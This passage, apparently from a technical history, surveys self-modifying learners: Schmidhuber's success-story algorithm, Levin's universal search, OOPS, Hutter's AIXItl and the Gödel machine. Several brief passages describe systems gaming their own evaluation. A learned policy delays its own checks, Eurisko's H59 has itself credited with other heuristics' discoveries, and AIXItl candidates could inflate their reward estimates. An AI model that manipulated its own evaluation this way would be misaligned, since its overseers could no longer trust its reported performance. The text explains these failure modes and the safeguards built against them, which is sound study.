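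Before costs, the true value of starting to think lies between the value of a single step, here zero, and the value of knowing everything, here half a point. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents a method that learns from experience where to place its estimate between these limits. Current language models that choose how long to reason face a version of the same decision.

### What access leaves undecided

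A programmer could write PRODIGY in 3-Lisp and let it reflect on its own interpreter. PRODIGY could then change how it checks rules, or replace its utility formula with one that gives every rule a high score. 3-Lisp would carry out either change, because the language describes how a program runs but contains no standard for judging how well it runs.

Smith noticed a related limit while writing his thesis. He had 3-Lisp working within a few weeks but needed most of a year to explain its design. He concluded that the principles that organize a program often appear nowhere in its code. A program that can read all of its own code may therefore still find no record of what a given line is for. Without that information, it can't evaluate whether a replacement is better.

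PRODIGY and Russell and Wefald's method have a standard for judging changes, but people supplied it, and it covers a narrow range of changes. PRODIGY can compare the time a rule saves with the time it adds, because the rule leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A change to the learning method is much harder to score because its effects come through later changes, as with a new test in the weather program.

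## Schmidhuber's self-modifying learners and the success-story algorithm

Between 1987 and 1997, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed several learners that can change how they learn. One of them scores such a change by all the reward that follows it. He began with *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, which drew partly on Eurisko. In it, he argues that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and that it should not stop at this first meta level.

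### Genetic programming applied to itself

In the thesis, the routines that swap branches between programs are themselves programs, with their own population. Schmidhuber (2017) calls this Meta-GP. One routine might swap branches at random, and another might swap only branches of similar size. A routine does well if the programs it produces do well. At the next level, which he calls Meta-Meta-GP, a third population can contain routines that recombine the swapping routines, and so on.

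Each new level multiplies the computation required. If scoring one swapping routine takes 1,000 trial programs, and scoring one routine at the next level takes 1,000 trial swapping routines, then that second score takes a million trial programs. Scoring a routine one level higher would take a billion.

The thesis also describes a small programming language that could extend itself, and Schmidhuber implemented it. He admitted that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that his computers were too weak to make one likely in a reasonable time. Thirty years later he still called the thesis the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI.

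### A network that edits its own weights

Schmidhuber then turned to neural networks. A neural network passes numbers between simple units, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. In a recurrent network, the units also feed their values back into the network at the next step, which lets it process sequences. Normally a fixed rule outside the network adjusts the weights. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) adds units through which the network can do this itself:

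- Some inputs receive the errors that the network made at the previous step.
- One group of outputs gives the address of a connection, and a special input then receives the weight of that connection.
- A second group of outputs gives the address of a connection to change, and one more output, Δ, gives the size of the change.

The addresses are binary numbers, so ten outputs are enough to address 1,000 connections. One output for each weight would not work, because every new output adds connections with their own weights.

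The network changes its weights by this formula:

new weight = old weight + Δ × g(d²)

Here d is the distance between a connection's address and the address given by the outputs. The function g is 1 when d is 0 and falls quickly towards 0 as d grows. If the outputs give the address 101 and Δ is 0.2, the weight at 101 might go from 0.5 to 0.7 while the others stay the same. If that connection leads to one of the addressing outputs, the network will select different weights to change from then on.

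Because all these steps are smooth functions, Schmidhuber could calculate how a small change in any starting weight would affect the total error over a sequence, including through every change the network makes to itself along the way. After each sequence, gradient descent adjusts each starting weight slightly to reduce this total. Training therefore favours starting weights that lead the network to change itself in useful ways.

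In *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993), Schmidhuber lists the formulas for computing activations and for reading and writing weights as fixed. Gradient descent and the error measure are fixed too. He argued that not everything can be adaptive, because something must always favour the algorithms that lead to better evaluations.

The training procedure also discards the final weights after each sequence and starts the next one from the adjusted starting weights. If the network finds a better way of learning partway through a sequence, it loses that improvement unless gradient descent finds starting weights that lead to it again. Schmidhuber suggested testing the final weights against the best ones so far and keeping them if they did better.

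The method is also slow. Each time step takes on the order of n² log n operations for a network with n connections, or about ten million when n is 1,000. Schmidhuber expected gradient descent to get stuck often, as Samuel had feared his checkers program would. Neither paper reports an experiment, because Schmidhuber only wanted to show that such an algorithm is possible.

### Checkpoints and reward per unit of time

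A real learner can't return to its starting point after every sequence. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) therefore treats every event in a learner's life as one that happens only once, and counts the time spent on learning against the learner's performance. The success-story algorithm applies this idea. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) describe it in full in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*.

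The learner's policy sets the probability of each action, and some actions edit the policy. An edit can make later edits more or less likely, or change what they do, so the design does not separate learning from learning to learn. Before each edit, the learner saves the old values on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The stack also contains checkpoints, each recording a time and the total reward up to that time.

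At certain moments the algorithm checks the stack. Write R(t) for the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the times of the checkpoints, oldest first. After the check, the remaining checkpoints must satisfy

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The learner must have collected reward faster since the first checkpoint than over its whole life, faster since the second than since the first, and so on. If the newest checkpoint fails this test, the algorithm restores the policy as it was at that checkpoint, removes the checkpoint and tests the one before it.

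Suppose the time is 100 and the total reward is 30. There are checkpoints at time 40, when the total was 6, and at time 80, when it was 24.

| Measured since | Reward | Time | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Time 40 | 24 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Time 80 | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |

The rate since time 80 is lower than the rate since time 40, so the algorithm undoes the last edit, which the learner made just after time 80. The rate since time 40 is higher than the lifetime rate, so the earlier edit stays. The algorithm then adds a new checkpoint at time 100.

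The last edit would have survived only if the learner had earned reward faster after time 80 than between times 40 and 80. In that earlier period it collected 18 points in 40 units of time, a rate of 0.45, so it needed more than 9 points in the next 20 units.

The older edit could also be undone later. If the learner collected no reward between times 100 and 200, its reward rate since time 40 would fall to 24/160, or 0.15. That would only equal its lifetime rate, so a check at time 200 would undo the edit.

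The algorithm credits an edit with all the reward that follows it, including reward earned through later edits. A change to how the learner learns can therefore survive because it led to better changes afterwards, an effect that the weather program's monthly comparison could not measure. But the better changes have to bring in more reward before a check removes the first one. No waiting time is right for every environment, so the policy can also include actions that influence when the next check takes place.

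The guarantee covers only the edits that survive, so a learner that never edits its policy also satisfies it. Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that the learner will find the best policy, and they say that nothing useful can be proved in general about how fast it improves.

### Learning to compute an eighth power

Schmidhuber tested the algorithm in several experiments with Jieyu Zhao, Marco Wiering and Nicol Schraudolph. In one, the learner wrote short programs from seven instructions. Four added, subtracted, multiplied and copied numbers, and a fifth jumped back to the start of the program. The sixth raised one probability in the policy by 15% and then rescaled all the alternatives so that they still added up to one. The seventh ended a series of edits. Each instruction started with a probability of 14.3%, which a single edit could raise to about 16.1%.

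The learner had to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. It received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct to within 0.0001 and nothing otherwise. As the learner improved, the experimenters gradually replaced each function with the next.

After about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the eighth power almost perfectly. Its program subtracted y from z, subtracted the result from x and squared the answer three times. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many. But the learner had trained on easier functions before the hardest one, and random search would not have, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of self-modification from the benefit of a graded series of tasks.

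The learner edited its policy about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those edits remained at the end. It used the editing instruction much more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. This suggests that it was adjusting its own learning, but the researchers said it was difficult to determine how far the learner had used self-modification to improve self-modification.

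### Mazes and locked doors

A maze experiment measured the success-story algorithm's contribution more directly. A single, more powerful learning method, an adaptive version of Levin's universal search, made all the edits. Whenever it found a program that led to a goal, it made that program's instructions more likely in later searches. The maze had 23 × 23 squares, and the number of goals rose from four to seven over 40 rounds. The researchers ran the method with and without the success-story algorithm, using the best learning rate they could find for each version.

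| When new goals appeared | Steps without the algorithm | Steps with the algorithm | Edits in force at the end, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reset | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 | 377 and 61 |
| Policy kept | 1,820,000 | 873,000 | 996 and 63 |

With the success-story algorithm, the learner completed the whole series of goals faster by keeping its policy from earlier goals than by starting again each time, whereas without the algorithm, keeping the policy made it slower. For example, the shortest program for the fifth goal ended with an instruction to walk and turn. Replacing this instruction with a jump gave a program for the sixth goal, but after succeeding with the fifth goal, the learner rarely tried a jump at that point in the program. As time passed without enough new reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of its edits to the policy. This made jumps more likely again,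 and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

The largest environment, used in a 1996 experiment, was an area of 600 × 500 pixels with obstacles and two agents. Agent A had to find a key and open a door for agent B, which then had to find a second key and open another door to clear the way to the goal. The agent that reached the goal received 5 points and the other received 3. Ignoring obstacles, two agents can occupy 90 billion combinations of positions, not counting which way they face and which keys they hold. Each agent could sense only up to 50 pixels ahead, so many different situations looked the same to it.

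At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. After 130,000 trials, or a billion cycles, trials were 60 times shorter, averaged over four simulations. Several variants of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, could not solve the task. However, the agents started with some useful instructions, including ones that turned them relative to their key, their door or the goal.

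### When reward rises for other reasons

The success-story algorithm never measures what would have happened without an edit. Suppose a learner that forecasts the weather makes a useless edit to itself in April. Its errors fall in summer because the weather is steadier, so the algorithm keeps the edit. The monthly routine in the weather program avoids this mistake by running the old and new versions on the same records, but a learner can't make this comparison if its experiences can't be repeated.

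A harmful edit can survive if the environment becomes easier. Suppose a learner earns 0.3 points per step, and the environment then changes so that the same policy would earn 0.5. If the learner makes a bad edit at that moment and earns only 0.4, its rate has still gone up, so the edit can pass the test. Similarly, a good edit can fail the test if the environment becomes harder.

Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that each check has to generalize from a single experience, and they treat an edit's survival as provisional. The algorithm assumes that edits that have passed every check so far will remain useful until the next one, when it measures them again. This works well when the lucky period ends, as summer does. If the environment stays easier, however, the rate after the bad edit stays at 0.4, above the earlier 0.3, and later checks will not remove it. The learner can still recover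 by making another edit that reverses the bad one and raises the rate to 0.5.

They also accept that the algorithm makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. But a learner can sometimes make progress even as its task becomes harder. In another experiment from 1996, three agents chased one another, and each gained a point for catching its prey and lost one for being caught. As all three learned, each faced better opponents, yet their stacks of surviving edits tended to grow. In such a game, an edit could also survive because an opponent had become worse.

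A policy that influences when checks happen can protect its own edits for a while. In the learners built from simple instructions, the instruction that ends a series of edits also sets how many more rewards, positive or negative, must arrive before the next check. An edit that stops all reward therefore delays its own evaluation. The researchers kept every instruction's probability at 0.001 or more so that the learner would eventually try something else. Unlike Eurisko's H59, the policy could not falsify the records, because the reward totals and the comparison were outside it.

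Schmidhuber later described the success-story algorithm's reliance on measurement as a drawback compared with the Gödel machine. The algorithm records which edits have been useful so far and does not necessarily favour the provably best ones.

### Learning without changing the weights

In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) observed that earlier attempts to learn a learning algorithm had relied on evolution, which limited them to models with few parameters. They trained recurrent networks by gradient descent instead, which made larger models practical.

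At each step, their network receives a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one. Each sequence might contain examples of a different quadratic function. To do well on average, the network has to infer the function from the examples. After training, its weights stay fixed, but its errors still fall during a new sequence because it stores what it has learned in the changing values of its units. Language models also pick up tasks from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

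This design uses two levels of learning. Gradient descent finds the learning algorithm, and the network then runs that algorithm as it processes a sequence. The network can't change its own weights, so it doesn't need the reading and writing units of the self-referential matrix.

### Newer networks that change their own weights

Kazuki Irie, Imanol Schlag, Róbert Csordás and Schmidhuber returned to the self-referential matrix in 2022 with a much cheaper way of making changes. Their network doesn't address its weights one at a time. At each step, its weight matrix W turns the input into an output and three further results: two lists of numbers, called the key k and the query q, and a step size β. Leaving out some rescaling, the matrix then changes by the formula

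new W = W + β (Wq − Wk) kᵀ

Wk is what the matrix currently produces for the key k, and Wq is what it should produce instead. When k is (1, 0), only the first column of W changes. If Wk is (0.2, 0.6), Wq is (0.6, 0.2) and the step size β is 0.5, that column moves halfway to Wq, from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4). In the full network, the same matrix also produces the next key, query and step size, so each change affects how the network changes itself later.

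Each such update takes work roughly proportional to the number of weights, which made possible the kind of experiments that Schmidhuber's 1993 design had lacked. Irie and his co-authors tested the network on recognizing new kinds of images from a few examples and on playing several video games, and reported competitive results. Gradient descent still chooses the starting matrix, and the update formula is fixed. The network also has no counterpart to the success-story stack. Training favours starting weights whose changes help on average, but once in use, the network does not test whether each change helped.

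Other researchers have replaced gradient descent with evolution. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Self-Modifying Neural Networks* (2020) evolves networks that control a simulated four-legged robot and adjust their own connections while it moves. If any leg stops working, the network has to keep the robot walking on the others. These networks adapted better than the same kind of network trained by gradient descent.

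In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google applied self-modification to language modelling. In their design, Hope, some modules change their weights as the model reads a text, and generate their own target values for these changes. The team reported that Hope did better on language modelling than a standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

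## Universal search and its successors

In the maze experiments, Schmidhuber's learner made its edits with an adaptive version of universal search, a method Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's method tries all possible programs, giving each a share of the time that depends on its initial probability, but it does not learn. Its successors use the same idea but also learn from solved problems, or prove things about programs before relying on them.

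### How universal search divides its time

Universal search works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. Factors are hard to find, but a program can quickly multiply them and compare the result with the original number. The search starts with a probability for every program, and these probabilities are its initial bias. A common choice halves the probability for each additional bit of length, so a program of 20 bits has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the probabilities add up to at most one.

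The search runs in phases. In phase i, each program p may run for up to

2ⁱ × P(p)

steps, where P(p) is its probability. The steps include checking its output. If no program finds a solution, the next phase doubles every limit and starts all the programs again.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It gets one step in phase 20, 512 in phase 29 and 1,024 in phase 30, which is enough. Since the probabilities add up to at most one, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total, so all 30 phases take at most 2³¹ − 2 steps, or about 2.1 billion.

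If the same program needs a million steps for a larger problem, the search solves it in phase 40, after at most 2.2 trillion steps. In both cases the search takes about two million times as long as the program. It never takes more than about 4/P(p) times as long, because the final phase allows the program less than twice the steps it needs, and the earlier phases together take no longer than the final one. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If the fastest program takes on the order of n² steps, so does universal search, even if nobody has discovered that program.

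The constant factor determines whether the method is useful, because it doubles with each additional bit in the program. On a computer that runs a billion steps per second, the search finds the 20-bit program in about two seconds. A 40-bit program with the same running time could take 26 days, and a 60-bit program could take 75,000 years, although 60 bits store only seven characters of ordinary text.

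Much cruder methods have the same kind of guarantee. Marcus Hutter, who worked in Schmidhuber's group, discusses one by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). The method lists all programs and gives the first one every second step, the second one every second remaining step, and so on. The 40th program gets only about one step in a trillion, yet the method is slower than that program by at most a constant factor.

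Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* sets out a stricter standard that takes constants into account. A search is bias-optimal if, within any total time T, it finds every solution that a program p can produce and check in P(p) × T steps. It is n-bias-optimal if it takes at most n times as long. For the 20-bit program, a bias-optimal search would need at most 1.05 billion steps, and universal search stays within a factor of four of that standard. But the standard takes the initial probabilities P(p) as given, so a bias-optimal search can still be hopelessly slow.

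The method is practical when there are few candidates. A programmer who can't tell which of two search methods will be faster can run both, giving each half the computing time, and finish in at most about twice the time the faster one would take alone.

### Learning better probabilities

Ray Solomonoff wanted a machine to learn its probabilities from the problems it had already solved. In *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability* (Solomonoff, 1989), he gives the machine a small set of concepts and trains it on a carefully designed sequence of problems. He later called one version the "Baby Machine". According to *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, it starts with little knowledge of particular problems but a very good learning algorithm. After solving simple problems, it updates its probabilities and uses them to search for solutions to harder ones.

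Storing earlier solutions can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a language has 64 equally likely instructions, and a problem needs a program of six instructions. The probability of that program is 1 in 64⁶, or about 1 in 69 billion. If four of those instructions solved an earlier problem, the machine can store them as a single new instruction. The program then has only three instructions, each chosen from 65, so its probability rises to about 1 in 275,000 and the search becomes about 250,000 times shorter.

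*Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) presents a version of Solomonoff's design implemented for desktop computers. The system generates candidate programs from a grammar with a probability for each rule. After solving a problem, it adjusts these probabilities, stores the solution for reuse and looks for pieces of code that occur often.

Solomonoff considered updating the probabilities harder than writing the training problems. He planned to start with existing machine-learning techniques and, with suitable training, let the system work on the updating problem, which would be learning of type II in Good's terms. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies Levin's guarantees to language models, which can supply learned probabilities for programs.

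Adaptive Levin search, the maze learner's method, has a simpler update rule. When a program succeeds, its probability rises at the expense of the others, by an amount set by a learning rate. As in the maze, this can slow later searches. If the probability of the next problem's solution falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, finding it takes ten times as long as it would have without learning. Schmidhuber also objected that the update rule was fixed and couldn't improve with experience.

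### Freezing solved programs

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), developed between 2002 and 2004, avoids the learning rate. OOPS freezes each program that solves a task. Later programs can't change the frozen code, but they can run it or edit and run a copy.

For each new task, OOPS divides its time into two halves:

- It spends one half on extensions of the most recent successful program, and tests them only on the new task.
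- It spends the other half on new programs. If the aim is a single program for all tasks so far, OOPS tests these on the earlier tasks too.

OOPS doesn't need to retest an extended program on earlier tasks, because the added instructions never run on them. It runs a program while writing it, and adds an instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code and needs another. On the earlier tasks, the program finds the solution before reaching that point.

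A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that may come after it, which changes the search, but only for continuations of that program. OOPS restores the old probabilities when it abandons the program. Because a candidate program may itself contain a better way of searching, OOPS doesn't need a separate meta level to look for one.

Schmidhuber shows that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, apart from some hardware overhead. Splitting its time, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs each slow it by a factor of two. Unlike an update in adaptive Levin search, freezing a solution doesn't lower the probability of any program that could already run. But as frozen programs accumulate, the useful parts among them generally become harder to find.

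### From ones and twos to the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks. Planning programs of the time, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail beyond 15 disks.

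A short recursive program, one that calls itself, solves the puzzle for any number of disks, n. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. But OOPS couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer.

Schmidhuber then trained OOPS on an easier problem, writing n ones followed by n twos. This can also be solved recursively, by writing a 1, solving the problem for n − 1, and writing a 2. OOPS started with 73 instructions and faced 30 tasks of each kind. In each task, one program had to handle every size up to n.

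| Task | Time since the start | What OOPS found |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | under 1 second | a program for this case only |
| n = 2 and n = 3 | 10 seconds and 1 minute | extensions of that program |
| n = 4 and n = 5 | about 1 hour | longer, clumsier extensions |
| n = 6 | 0.3 days | a new five-instruction program for every n |
| n = 7 to 30 | 20 milliseconds later | the same program |
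| Hanoi, 2 disks | over 1 day | a new program for up to two disks |
| 3 disks | about 3 days | a ten-instruction program for every n |
| 4 to 30 disks | about 4 days | the same program |

The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probability of every instruction in the earlier solution, including those for defining and calling a recursive procedure. The remaining seven build the Hanoi procedure without calling the earlier solution. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the last seven instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ without the increase. Schmidhuber estimated that the earlier solution made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

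Much of the success depended on Schmidhuber's choices. He picked the easier problem, gave the Hanoi instructions low numbers that were easy for a program to compute, and raised the probabilities of some instructions by hand. He also calculated that, with only the seven instructions needed for the Hanoi procedure, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without any training. The experiment shows that OOPS can transfer something useful between two problems when a person puts them in a helpful order. OOPS doesn't generate easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer to solve than the final task alone.

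Even in a good sequence of tasks, the step from one task to the next must be small. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits of physics, might within a minute find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but that an additional 300 bits would be out of reach for centuries.

### Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs

Universal search is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as computing it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster one takes on the order of n^2.81. Hutter knew of no way to check a product more quickly than by computing it, and universal search would have to check an enormous number of candidate products.

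His algorithm therefore looks for a proof that a program is correct before it relies on the program's answer. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, it searches through proofs instead of programs. Given a formal specification of the problem and an input x, it runs three processes at once:

- The first, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs. Whenever one shows that a program meets the specification and never exceeds a certain time limit, the process adds the program and its limit to a list.
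- The second, also with 10%, calculates these limits for the input x and picks the program with the lowest.
- The third, with 80%, runs the program that is currently in first place, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on. It switches programs if the second process finds a faster one.

Hutter proved that for any program with a provable time limit t(x), the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

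where c and d don't depend on x. If someone could prove that an undiscovered program multiplies the tables in n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would be only about five times slower for large enough tables, and nobody would need to supply the program or the proof. The factor of five replaces the huge factor in universal search.

The huge number is now in c, which covers the proof search and doubles with each additional bit of proof length. If the shortest suitable proof takes 1,000 bits, c is greater than 10³⁰⁰. The algorithm also repeats its proof search for every input. Hutter acknowledged that his bounds for c and d are "tremendous".

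### When one test takes a lifetime

All these methods assume that a program can fail without lasting consequences. OOPS can return a simulated robot arm to its starting position after each attempt, but it might not be able to reset a real one. The problem is worse for a learner that has to collect as much reward as possible over a single life. Schmidhuber points out that universal search could test only one way of acting in that life, because its value depends on the reward it brings over all of it.

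Such a learner has to predict which actions will bring reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent can open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n francs and the right box 2ⁿ francs. The left box is better for the first nine trials, so a search for the policy that would have worked best so far picks it again in the tenth. But in that trial the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024. A good learner would work out the pattern and switch in time. Schmidhuber proposed using one OOPS to search for a program that predicts the environment and a second to search for actions that do well according to these predictions, but he left open whether this would be near-optimal.

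Hutter's AIXI, which he described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000, makes such predictions with every possible program. It builds on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which shorter explanations of the data get more weight. AIXI considers all programs q that could be running its environment and that fit everything it has observed so far. It rates a policy p by the formula

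V(p) = sum over all q of 2^(−length of q) × (future reward of p in q)

and takes the next action of the policy with the highest rating. Suppose only two environment programs fit the observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. The shorter one gets four times as much weight. If policy A would earn 5 points in the first environment and none in the second, it scores 4 × 5 = 20. If policy B would earn 2 and 10, it scores 4 × 2 + 10 = 18, so AIXI follows A. If a new observation then rules out the shorter program, AIXI switches to B.

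Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But no computer can run AIXI, because its ratings of possible actions are incomputable. A program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the action AIXI would choose, but it can never tell whether its current guess is that action.

Hutter therefore designed a time-bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl carries out the action with the highest estimate. A program could win every time by outputting a huge number, much as Eurisko's H59 raised its worth by having itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries. To prevent this, AIXItl first searches all proofs of up to L bits and keeps only the programs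 proved never to overestimate their reward. As a result, a program that acts well without a provably valid high estimate will lose to one that has one.

According to Schmidhuber, this set-up takes on the order of L × 2ᴸ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ. Hutter puts the set-up at L² × 2ᴸ, because checking a single proof takes on the order of L² steps. The difference hardly matters, since with proofs of up to 1,000 bits the set-up takes more than 10³⁰⁰ steps by either estimate. With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps each, a single cycle takes about 10³⁶ steps.

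### What stays fixed

None of these designs can rewrite the procedure that divides up its time.

| Design | What can change with experience | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Universal search | nothing | the initial probabilities and the phases |
| Solomonoff's learner | the probabilities | the update method, at least at first |
| Adaptive Levin search | the probabilities | the update rule and learning rate |
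| OOPS | the stock of frozen programs, and the probabilities within a trial | frozen code and the division of time |
| Hutter's algorithm | nothing from one input to the next | the proof search and the 10/10/80 split |
| AIXItl | which program chooses the action | the proof search, the limits t, l and L, and the selection rule |

OOPS comes closest to improving its own search, because a candidate program can change the probabilities for its continuations. But the outer procedure still spends half its time on extensions of the latest solution, however rarely they succeed. In Hutter's designs, the proof search accounts for most of the enormous constants, and that search can't look for a faster version of itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also starts with a proof search based on Levin's phases, but it can replace that search once it proves that the replacement is useful.

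## The Gödel machine, which rewrites only what it proves useful

In 2003, Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can prove things about all of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. He revised it several times up to 2006. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine runs two programs in parallel, a solver and a proof searcher. The solver works on the task, and any existing method, such as AIXItl, can serve as the first solver. The proof searcher looks for a program, called switchprog, that rewrites the machine's code, together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs switchprog, which can replace the solver, the searcher or both.

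The machine's builders supply a utility function, such as the expected sum of all rewards until the end of the machine's life. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the task is to settle Goldbach's conjecture quickly, and the reward can be 1/t, where t is the time needed to find and check a proof or disproof. In another, a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots can earn reward in proportion to how long it survives.

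### The axioms

The searcher can prove things about the machine and its surroundings only if it has axioms that describe them. The initial program contains six groups of these axioms.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each instruction changes the machine's storage | the instruction pointer moves on by one unless a jump is due |
| Reward | the cost of instructions and actions, and the value of certain inputs | the input 11 in a certain place adds 3 to the total reward |
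| Environment | how the surroundings may respond to the machine's outputs | surroundings that are hard to compute are unlikely |
| Uncertainty and strings | probability theory, arithmetic and operations on strings of bits | the rules for combining probabilities |
| Initial state | the contents of storage at the first step, including the program itself | bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | the quantity to maximize | the expected sum of future rewards |

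The environment axioms can assume as little as that some computable process generates the inputs, or they can describe a completely predictable environment. Together with the other groups of axioms, they let the searcher derive forecasts. In one of Schmidhuber's example theorems, if certain bits of the machine's storage and input have given values, a particular pattern will appear in the input within 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8%.

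### Instructions that extend a proof

Hutter's algorithm goes through all proofs in order of length, so a long proof takes an enormous amount of time to reach. The Gödel machine's searcher instead tries proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short program with a loop can write a very long proof if the steps follow a pattern. The searcher divides its time among proof techniques the way universal search divides time among programs.

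A proof technique can read everything in storage, including the searcher that is running it. It can change the proof and switchprog only through six special instructions:

- **get-axiom** adds an axiom to the proof.
- **apply-rule** applies a rule of inference to two theorems already in the proof and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit them, the machine stops the proof technique.
- **delete-theorem** removes a theorem to free storage, after which the proof technique can no longer use it.
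- **state2theorem** reads part of the machine's storage and adds what it finds as a theorem.
- **set-switchprog** installs a new candidate rewrite.
- **check** tests whether the latest theorem justifies running that candidate.

Suppose a proof contains "the lever is down" and "if the lever is down, a reward follows". The instruction apply-rule can then add "a reward follows", but not "no reward follows", because no rule of inference derives that from the two theorems. A proof technique may waste time on useless theorems, but it cannot insert an invalid step, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof checker. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a shorter 2005 version of the design, has five of these instructions and omits delete-theorem.

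The instruction state2theorem lets the machine use observations in its proofs. To prove what is in its storage after seven million steps, the searcher could trace every instruction since the start, but reading the storage directly is much quicker. The resulting theorem includes the time it describes. If a proof technique calls state2theorem at step 7,770,000, the theorem might describe the storage at step 7,775,555, because the instruction needs time to run its own checks and read the clock. The instruction does not read anything that would change during the reading, such as the instruction pointer.

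A diagram in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) shows which parts of storage each component can write to. Only the hardware writes the clock and the inputs, and switchprog can overwrite the initial software. Proof techniques have their own working area, so untested code can't alter the solver or the searcher. In Eurisko, by contrast, any heuristic could edit the safeguards.

### The target theorem

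The machine has a single bit, switchbit, which starts at 0. Setting it to 1 commits the machine to running switchprog. The acceptance rule requires a proof of a target theorem, which has this form:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

Here u is the utility function, s(t₁) is the machine's state at time t₁, and Env(t₁) is the state of its surroundings. The left side is the utility of running switchprog at time t₁. The right side is the utility of keeping the current program, which continues working on the task and looking for other rewrites.

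The theorem has to specify a time because proving and switching both take time. Suppose the searcher starts at step 1 million to prove that switching at that step would be useful, and finishes at step 4 million. By then the machine's state has changed and less of its life remains, so the same rewrite might no longer be worth making, even if the theorem is true. The searcher must therefore choose a future step, say 9 million, and prove that switching will be useful then.

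When a proof technique calls check, the machine tests whether the latest theorem has the right form and then whether enough time is left before t₁. If the proof is ready at step 8.4 million, the machine sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed step 9 million and runs switchprog. It ignores a proof that is ready only at step 9.1 million and continues the search.

### A rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine

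The searcher doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly, since it only needs to show which one is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. Suppose this subroutine accounts for a fifth of the searcher's steps, and running switchprog takes 10,000 steps. After the rewrite, a search that used to take 100 steps takes 90. The machine recovers the 10,000 steps after search work that would previously have taken 100,000, which is a tiny part of a long life. A proof could go as follows:

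1. By the hardware axioms and the text of both subroutines, the new one gives the same output as the old one for every input, in half the steps.
2. The rest of the program stays the same, so the rewritten machine will find the same further rewrites as the old one would have found, but sooner.
3. Finding them sooner brings enough extra reward to outweigh the cost of switching.

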